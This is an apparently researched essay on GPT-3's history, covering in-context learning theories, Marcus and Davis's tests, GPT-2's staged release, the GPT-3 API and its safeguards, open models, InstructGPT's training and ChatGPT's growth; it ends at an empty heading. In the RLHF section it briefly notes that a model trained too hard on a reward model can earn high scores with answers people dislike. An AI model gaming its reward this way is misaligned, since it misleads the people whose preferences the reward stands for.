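In translation, the examples must mostly help GPT-3 recognize a task it learned in training, because 64 pairs of sentences are too few to teach French. The team's best evidence that GPT-3 could learn a new task from examples was its performance on scrambled words, which it could hardly ever restore without them. But the team used the same instruction for all five kinds of scrambling, including reversed words and words with stray punctuation. The examples therefore also showed which kind of scrambling GPT-3 had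 to undo, so its low scores without examples do not prove that it lacked the skill.

Invented words are a clearer case, because their meaning can only have come from the prompt. The team told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other" and then went out for ice cream. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took such abilities as a sign that a network trained on enough varied text learns how to learn, without anyone designing it to.

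Researchers have since offered several explanations. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford described in-context learning in 2021 as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the examples to work out which task it is facing:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, task}) \; P(\text{task} \mid \text{examples})$$

Suppose that, before any examples, a model gives some other task 100 times the probability of translation. If each example is ten times as likely under translation as under the other task, then after three examples translation is ten times as probable. The model's skill at translation, the first factor in the sum, stays the same, so the model is recognizing the task.

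In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks fell only a little. The models seemed to need the examples mainly for the format and the kind of text to expect. But a year later Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google swapped the labels consistently, labelling positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. Small models ignored the swap, but the largest ones followed it, and they had to take that rule from the prompt because it contradicted their training.

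In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, pairs of attention heads in different layers that complete repeated patterns. If a text contains "Gigamuru plays" and later "Gigamuru" again, the first head adds to the vector for "plays" the information that "Gigamuru" came before it. At the second "Gigamuru", the other head uses that information to locate "plays" and raises its probability as the next word. This works even for words that were not in the training data. Induction heads appeared early in training, just as models suddenly got better at using earlier text. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the heads removed much of that ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

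A third account connects in-context learning to gradient descent. Let the prompt contain pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and let a linear model $y = Wx$ start with $W = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$W = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad Wx = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

The second formula is linear attention, with the $x_i$ as keys, the $y_i$ as values and the new question $x$ as the query. Schmidhuber's fast weights use the same algebra. A layer of linear attention can thus do one step of training on the examples in its prompt, and Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that small transformers with linear attention, trained on regression problems, ended up doing very nearly that. But GPT-3 has softmax attention and learned from web text, so it is much less certain that it does anything similar.

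In 2025 Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google pointed out a more general link. If the prompt changes the vector that enters a feed-forward network from $a$ to $a'$, the effect on its first matrix is the same as leaving the vector alone and changing the matrix:

$$W a' = \left(W + \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{a^\top a}\right) a$$

So a prompt acts like a small, temporary edit to the parameters. Because the equation holds for any change of input, including a useless one, it can't show whether the model has learned something.

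These accounts are compatible, because the Bayesian one describes which answer a good predictor should give, while the others describe how a transformer might compute it. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders could not look for induction heads in it. GPT-3 probably both recognised familiar tasks, such as translation, and picked up simple new rules and words from the prompt.

### The critics' examples

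Three months after the paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that GPT-3 had little idea what its words meant. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They thought it had learned only which phrases tend to follow which, and that it produced this ending because stories in which someone can't smell a drink often end badly.

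Marcus and Davis knew that other prompts could get better answers. When they presented the same story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. This result could mean that the model had the knowledge all along, but they argued that a user can't tell in advance which wording will work. Both points are sound, since a model can have an ability that one prompt fails to show, and one correct answer is weak evidence that the ability is reliable.

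Marcus and Davis's complete list has 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, totals they called "essentially meaningless". *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) explains that they designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled well. The totals therefore do not measure how often GPT-3 went wrong.

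Other people asked whether such failures would disappear as models grew. Marcus had published a similar list for GPT-2 in January 2020, and the LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reported that GPT-3 got those questions right when the prompt presented Stephen Hawking as the person answering. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander made this a general prediction, describing a cycle in which critics find tasks that a model fails, a bigger model solves them, and the critics find new ones.

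In June 2022 the critics reran 80 of their prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports a success rate of 50 percent, up from 45 percent. The answers were much less bizarre, but some had got worse. When asked how many frogs remained after starting with six, removing two and adding three, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but the new version answered five. The rerun is weak evidence about Alexander's bet because it tested the effect of two more years of development rather than the effect of size.

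GPT-4 did much better. After its release in 2023, the author of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* gave it all the questions from Alexander's post, and it answered every one correctly. They included four of the best-known examples from 2020:

| Situation | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | It won't taste great (flawed) | Correct |
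| A table too wide for the door | Saw the door in half | Turn the table sideways (correct) | Correct |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | It keeps falling on the floor | Ash gets into the drink (correct) | Correct |
| A lawyer whose suit is stained | Wears a bathing suit to court | Still a failure, according to Marcus | Correct |

By then these prompts were famous, and GPT-4 may have seen them in training. Similar suspicions predated GPT-4. In March 2022, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* reported that a question about a meaningless correlation, which GPT-3 had once answered with nonsense, now got the same sensible answer every time, and raised the possibility that OpenAI had fixed it by hand. One reader of the GPT-4 post tried a couple of reworded examples, and GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorisation.

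None of these four failures is known to persist in a current model. Marcus accepted that correct answers had become more likely, but in a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. That claim is harder to test than the answer to a single prompt, and the original prompts no longer help much. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his tests up to July 2025 and includes no further full rerun of those prompts. By then he was giving chatbots undergraduate mathematics problems.

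## From GPT-2's staged release to the GPT-3 API, 2019 to 2021

AI researchers usually put a trained model online with the paper about it. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with people in the field, Shevlane explains this as a scientific habit. No description of a model is as complete as the model itself, and other researchers need its parameters to check that it performs as claimed. But anyone who downloads the parameters can also put the model to use. OpenAI broke with this habit twice. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and in 2020 it kept GPT-3's parameters to itself and sold access through an API.

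### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper, along with the smallest of the four GPT-2 models and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse the full model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. People could already write all of these by hand, so the worry was that a program would produce them cheaply and in large quantities.

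OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build the same model, but hoped that withholding its own would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

| 2019 | Largest model available to download | Released at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and code for generating text |
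| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Nagel (2019), in *OpenAI Language Model Update*, dates the last stage of the release to 5 November. From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with selected partners, and by August it had agreements with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's texts, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect GPT-2's output, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases.

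### Copies by students

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, one of the creators of ULMFiT, estimated the cost of replicating it. GPT-1 had taken a month to train on eight GPUs and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so 80 rented GPUs should be able to train it in a month for about 50,000 dollars, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) concluded that the delay would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, but that the price would keep out small organisations and not the foreign governments whose disinformation campaigns he feared most. He could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

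Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size on chips that Google lends to researchers for free. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on it, announced that he would publish it on 1 July, and asked for objections. According to the LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, OpenAI staff talked with him for an hour without persuading him to hold it back, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed his mind. Leahy concluded that GPT-2 itself was not the main issue, because a researcher would some day build something truly dangerous, and by then it should be normal to delay a release for safety without facing ridicule. His decision was mostly symbolic, because his copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2. In *Addendum*, he admitted to beginner's mistakes in testing it, such as letting training and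 test data mix.

In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, trained a better copy of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and put it online. Google again provided the computing, which was worth about 50,000 dollars, as Howard had estimated. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most data sets, and argued that many others could do the same if two beginners could.

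By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Withholding the model had therefore kept anything like it off the public internet for about six months.

### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In one group of readers, 72 percent found these articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Kreps and McCain then ran a second experiment without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 articles with each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script cleaned up the articles. For each model, 200 people read one article each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps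 and McCain added the three ratings and converted the sum to a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of almost 3 out of 4 on each question. Many readers wrote that they could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars in it. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, adds that readers tended to explain away errors if the story seemed plausible.

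The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave this as a reason to publish the largest. The argument is weak, because it compares the model only with the one OpenAI had already released. The same experiment found a much bigger difference between the 355- and 774-million-parameter models, but it dates from October, two months after OpenAI had released the latter. A developer that always compares a new model with its last release can justify a large overall change through a series of small ones. All the articles also came from a single news story, so the gap between the two largest models might be larger on other subjects.

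OpenAI fine-tuned a relative of BERT to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages, and in the laboratory it was right about 95 percent of the time. That is too low for practical use. Suppose that machines wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website and that the detector misjudges 5 percent of each kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 written by people, so more than four in five of the posts it flags are false positives. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. An opponent can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the language model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left a simpler detector unchanged, that detector's accuracy fell from about 84 to 76 percent.

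Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four extremist ideologies, and the resulting models quickly adopted each ideology's vocabulary and arguments. An existing detector missed most of the models' output. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be good grounds for suspicion.

There was little evidence of actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues watched online forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns, where they found some talk of using GPT-2 but no working tools. The talk had declined by May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs but almost none about governments or criminal groups, as the team acknowledged. The team knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

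### The argument over withholding it

Many language researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the model to a few journalists, whose headlines included "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while academics who could have checked the risks had no access. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security. Under that practice, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program keeps it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, and then publishes. OpenAI had no manufacturer to warn and no fix to wait for, and in February 2019 it had set no date for publishing the full model.

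Zhang (2019) argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that knowing about a deceptive technology protects people from it, while knowing about a destructive one, such as nuclear weapons, does not. People who know about Photoshop are protected from doctored photographs. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew it was possible. On this view, the best defence against machine-written text was to make it familiar. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text from such models, so withholding them hindered detection more than it hindered copying of the models.

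Zelikman (2019) replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the comparison with Photoshop fails because people mostly communicate in words, not pictures. He mainly feared fake public support. A comment under a news article needs only a sentence or two, so GPT-2's trouble with long texts would not matter, and thousands of varied comments could look like a consensus. A sceptical public would have no easy remedy. Websites could verify every user, which would end anonymity, or people could listen only to those they already trusted. Zelikman expected someone to copy the model within months but thought the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond.

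Much of this dispute was about how useful a few months would be. Detection research made progress in that time, though the lawmakers Zelikman had mentioned had hardly begun. Nobody found a harm that the delay had prevented, and it could have prevented only a little because students had made their own copies of the model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, judged that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 but might set a precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended it on similar grounds, arguing that the field would need examples of how to handle dangerous research and that someone had to create them. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared forecasts of such dangers to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

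OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2's staged release, and they might have hesitated to publish embarrassing results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. Staged release also depends on keeping the model file secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering it as a hosted service.

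### Text in, text out

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI announced its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3 and several smaller models. A developer's program sent a prompt over the internet with settings such as the maximum length of the reply. OpenAI's servers ran the model and returned the text it generated.

The prompt replaces a program written for one task. To sort customers' emails, a developer could write out three old emails, each followed by the word "refund", "delivery" or "other", then add the new email and ask for one more word. With a different prompt, the same service could translate, which was all Google's 2016 API could do. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, that users would need "no machine learning expertise".

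OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of releasing its weights (its parameters). The revenue would pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few outside big companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer's access, which would be impossible once people had downloaded the weights.

GPT-3 was far too large for a single GPU, so the second reason explains why small firms would want a hosted service. It doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't also publish the weights, but the other two reasons do. If OpenAI had published the weights, competitors could have sold the same service without paying for the training, and customers OpenAI had cut off could have switched to those competitors. Safety and revenue were both reasons to keep the weights private, so the decision alone doesn't show how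 much each mattered to OpenAI.

### Reviewing each product

The API began as a private beta. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes it as free for two months, with a waiting list. Early testers included Reddit, the legal technology company Casetext and researchers at Middlebury. Developers in the beta could experiment, but needed OpenAI's approval before offering a product to the public. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky and open-ended it was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

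Open-endedness mattered because of the fears about GPT-2. A product that lets anyone enter any prompt and get unlimited text is as easy to misuse as the model itself, while a product that uses the same model only to sort emails into three groups is nearly useless to a propagandist. OpenAI suggested ways to narrow a product, such as limiting the length of inputs and outputs, restricting the topics or having a person check each text before anyone else saw it. It banned spam, harassment, radicalisation and astroturfing, the fake public support that Zelikman had feared.

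By March 2021 OpenAI also required safeguards such as rate limits, which cap how much text a user can request in a given time. These limits address the fear of mass-produced text, since a spammer needs thousands of messages and an ordinary user only a few. OpenAI's staff looked for signs of misuse and attacked some products to find weaknesses. A content filter classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. OpenAI set it to be cautious and accepted that it would flag many harmless texts.

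### AI Dungeon

Latitude, a Utah start-up, launched the text adventure AI Dungeon in December 2019, a month after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Players could type any action, and the model wrote what happened next. Bicknell reports in *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* that 100,000 people played in the first week, and that after six weeks the game had more than a million players and 6 million stories. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3. Simonite (2021) notes in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that OpenAI's marketing presented the game as an example of what its technology could do.

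This was a risky product by OpenAI's own standard, because the game was built around letting players type anything. Some players used it to generate sexual stories involving children. Latitude had not planned to police private stories. It told Utah Business, which published Bicknell's article, that it preferred to help players avoid content they didn't want to see. OpenAI would not accept that approach to sexual content involving children, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want."

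In April 2021 Latitude introduced an automatic filter, and its staff began reading flagged stories. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* reports that the filter blocked the sentence "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Players were furious about the false alarms and about strangers reading stories they had thought were private. Futurism considered the caution justified, and noted that Latitude still allowed stories with violence or with sex between consenting adults.

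The case supports OpenAI's third reason for using an API. The company had leverage over Latitude because it could end the game's access to GPT-3, while the first version of AI Dungeon had run on GPT-2 weights that OpenAI could not take back. But OpenAI's controls had not prevented the problem. A reviewer can judge a product's design before launch but can't foresee what a million people will type into it. Finding out requires monitoring what they write, so using the power to withdraw access to protect the public meant that users lost some privacy. A crude filter also penalized many players for what a few had done.

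### Prices

The free period ended on 1 October 2020. Gwern posted the price list on Reddit, as Synced (2020) reported.

| Plan | Price per month | Tokens included | Each further 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free, for up to three months | 100,000 | – |
| Create | 100 dollars | 2 million | 8 cents |
| Build | 400 dollars | 10 million | 6 cents |
| Scale | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |

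Two million tokens are about 3,000 pages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*, so a page cost a little over 3 cents. That was far less than a human writer would charge, but few-shot prompts made simple jobs expensive, because OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the reply. If the email sorter's examples took up 1,500 tokens and each new email 100, every email would cost 6.4 cents on the Build plan, and the plan's 400 dollars would cover about 6,250 emails. Without the examples, an email would cost 0.4 cents.

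### How far GPT-3 spread

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI the year before. The licence allowed Microsoft to build GPT-3 into its own products. Everyone else could still use the model through the API, and OpenAI said it had already received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). *GPT-3 for All* describes Microsoft's commercial access as exclusive, and mentions that GPT-3 soon powered a feature of Microsoft's Power Apps that turned plain language into code. In late 2021 Microsoft also began offering GPT-3 to selected business customers through its cloud service, Azure.

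In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported that more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, that tens of thousands of developers were working with it and that it generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. One of the apps, Viable, summarised customer complaints. Algolia, a search company, said its app answered complex questions correctly four times as often as BERT.

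If the 300 apps produced all the words, they averaged 15 million a day each. At 1,000 words per user, the average app would have had 15,000 daily users, though a few popular products such as AI Dungeon surely produced a large share of the text. At the Build plan's rate, OpenAI would have earned about 257,000 dollars a day from the generated text alone. It probably earned much less, since large customers negotiated their prices and could choose smaller models.

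All these figures come from OpenAI, which had an interest in making them look large. It did not say how many people used the apps or how much of the text anyone paid for. Even if the figures are accurate, Google Translate had handled more than 20 times as many words a day in 2016. There were far more developers than apps, so most developers had not yet launched anything.

GPT-3 spread to more kinds of work than Google Translate had, and a different group of people built with it. OpenAI said that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software, and that several were programming for the first time. Building on BERT had required programming skills and usually labelled examples. The API removed both requirements for anyone who could write a good prompt and get past the waiting list.

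In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts programmers' code, launched a preview of GitHub Copilot. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on publicly available code. Copilot sent the code around the programmer's cursor to the model as a prompt, so users didn't have to know what a prompt was. It showed the model's continuation in grey, and the programmer could accept it with one key or ignore it. Deep TabNine had done something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. Copilot fitted OpenAI's idea of a narrow product, because it stayed on one topic and a person looked at each suggestion.

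OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) credited this to progress with its safeguards. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). The rules barred sexual, violent, hateful and political content, among other kinds. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would keep reviewing every project. OpenAI was much less cautious than in February 2019, since anyone in a supported country could now sign up, though it could still close accounts.

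### Open models and the case against the API

Some researchers did not want to depend on OpenAI's permission. Connor Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open GPT-3. In June 2021 it released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that anyone could download. GPT-J performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size, but was far weaker than the full GPT-3. At two bytes per parameter, it took up 12 gigabytes, so it ran on a single GPU. Models the size of the full GPT-3 followed in 2022, when Meta offered its OPT-175B to researchers on request and an international project called BigScience published BLOOM. Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness* points out that Meta also shared OPT's training code and the logbook of its training run.

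The political objection to closed access is that it lets one company decide who may use a powerful tool, for what purpose and at what price. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever* called it unsustainable to leave such decisions to a few rich companies. The scientific objection is that an API gives researchers only a model's output. They could not examine GPT-3's attention heads or search its training data for test questions. They also could not be sure of repeating an experiment, because OpenAI said it was constantly upgrading the service. OpenAI had a programme for academics, but in September 2020 it was admitting very few of them, with tens of thousands of applicants waiting.

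A partial reply is that publishing the weights would not have spread power very far. *Open for Business* (2023), which is critical of the large AI companies, argues that even the most open models don't give people the resources to build such a system from scratch, and don't make it cheaper to run one for many users. A small firm in 2020 could do more with OpenAI's API than with weights it had no machine to run. But a university with a GPU cluster could have studied the weights, and competing hosts could have offered the model under different rules and prices.

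The other reply is that misuse is harder to stop once people can download a model. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse, and had it write thousands of posts there. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the fine-tuned model, blocked further downloads, but nobody could take back the copies people already had or stop others from repeating the experiment with GPT-J. By contrast, OpenAI could have closed the account of a customer who tried this with GPT-3.

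OpenAI could also have given GPT-3's weights to a limited number of universities under contract, at some risk of a leak. It had done much the same with its GPT-2 partners, and Meta's terms for OPT later gave researchers what they needed while keeping the largest model from the general public. The strongest objection to the API is therefore that it limited research access. An API is easiest to justify for the most capable models, because withdrawing access protects the public only while no equally good model can be downloaded.

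In 2019 EFF warned that OpenAI's example might lead other companies to publish less. OpenAI itself later did so. It had described the design of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in detail while withholding the weights. But its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety, as VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI’s GPT-4 paper as ‘masquerading as research’* recounts.

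## From developers to the general public, 2022 to 2026

By the end of 2021 anyone in a supported country could sign up for GPT-3, but few people outside the software industry had signed up. A year later ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release. Whether deep learning had already reached mass use by then depends on what counts as use.

| Kind of use | Start, for text | Who chooses the task | Reach |
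|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning inside a product | September 2016, Google Translate | The company | Over 500 million users in 2016 |
| A general model open to developers | June 2020 with a waiting list, November 2021 without | The developer | Tens of thousands of developers in 2021 |
| A general model used directly by the public | November 2022, ChatGPT | The user | Over 1.2 billion users a week in December 2026 |

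The dates for speech begin earlier because Google's voice recognition on Android phones started using neural networks in 2012. Google's use of BERT in Search from 2019 belongs in the first row because searchers got better results without choosing to use a language model. OpenAI changed how it trained its models in the more than two years between the launches of the API and ChatGPT.

### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

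GPT-3 continues text, and the most likely continuation of an instruction is sometimes another instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, gives an example. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, none about a frog. InstructGPT, which had been trained to follow instructions, began the story.

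The team hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. At first the contractors also had to write the prompts, because OpenAI's customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI then put an early version of InstructGPT on its Playground, a web page where customers could try models, and collected their prompts.

Contractors wrote the answers they thought the model should give to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers with the usual next-token loss.

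Writing good answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that produces a single number $r$ for an answer instead of a next token. Its loss for one pair is

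$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the better answer's reward is higher by 2, the reward model gives an 88 percent probability that a contractor would prefer it, and the loss is 0.13. If the worse answer's reward is higher by 2, the loss is 2.13.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It needed only prompts, about 31,000 of them. The model wrote an answer $y$ to each prompt $x$, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to increase

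$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the model that had learned only from demonstrations. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the contractors' preferences, so a language model trained too hard to raise its score can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. The second term discourages this with a penalty, which is $4.6\beta$ for an answer that training has made 100 times as probable.

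Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including SQuAD and French-to-English translation. Mixing in next-token training on the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on reversed most of these losses. For the largest model, training on the demonstrations used 4.9 petaflop-days of compute and reinforcement learning used 60, together less than 2 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

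### A small model that raters preferred to GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes and tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better in these comparisons than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

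When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time over plain GPT-3. They still preferred it 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given added text before the customer's prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best text to add, and the comparison used the best one they found.

Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the raters who had produced it, which suggests that the model had not just learned the raters' taste. Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The raters were still a small group, who agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons and had to guess what each customer wanted.

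A greater limitation is that people could prefer an answer for reasons other than how much the model knew. About 57 percent of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing or for ideas, where following the request mattered more than knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger versions improved. Even the largest one, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, accepted the premise and offered several theories. The experiment is therefore good evidence that instruction training made GPT-3 much more useful to these customers, but no evidence that the small model knew as much as the large one.

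The customers' prompts also mattered. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tests rewritten as instructions, raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time. Those collections contain many classification tasks and short-answer questions, which are easy to score but made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests.

### ChatGPT's release

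OpenAI made InstructGPT available through its API in January 2022 and released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview" on a web page. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT used InstructGPT's methods with a new kind of data, for which trainers wrote conversations as both the user and the assistant and ranked alternative replies. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year.

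For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on the chatbot. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT did not differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was "more accessible and usable". Liam Fedus added that the conversational data had helped a great deal. None of the four had expected such success, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said they did not understand what was driving it.

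Fedus told The Verge (2024) that before the launch only about a tenth of the early testers had used the chatbot every day, though two of them talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Schulman decided on the launch two weeks before it happened. Some employees bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023).

| Date | Reported users | Origin of the figure |
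|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million after five days | OpenAI's leaders, on Twitter |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month | UBS, an investment bank, from web-traffic estimates |
| About the same time | More than 30 million | Two unnamed people who had seen the figures |
| September 2025 | 700 million a week | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million a week | OpenAI |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI |

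Early estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers are uncertain. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) popularized the estimate of 100 million users. That estimate relied on data from Similarweb, an analytics firm that also put daily visitors in January at 13 million. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, put more trust in another press report of just over 30 million users and 5 million visits a day, because Similarweb has to extrapolate from the browsers it can observe. Similarweb may also count a person with a phone and a laptop as two visitors. The true number of users in January 2023 could be anywhere between the two estimates.

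AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traced the claim that ChatGPT's growth set a record to a UBS analyst, who had said only that he and his colleagues could not remember an app growing so fast. Pokémon GO, a 2016 mobile game, had grown much faster. But the game had months of advance publicity, while AI Impacts found no news article that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

The growth was also unsteady. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7 percent in June 2023, according to Similarweb estimates reported in Fortune (2023), which raised the possibility that people were tiring of chatbots.

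### Users in 2026

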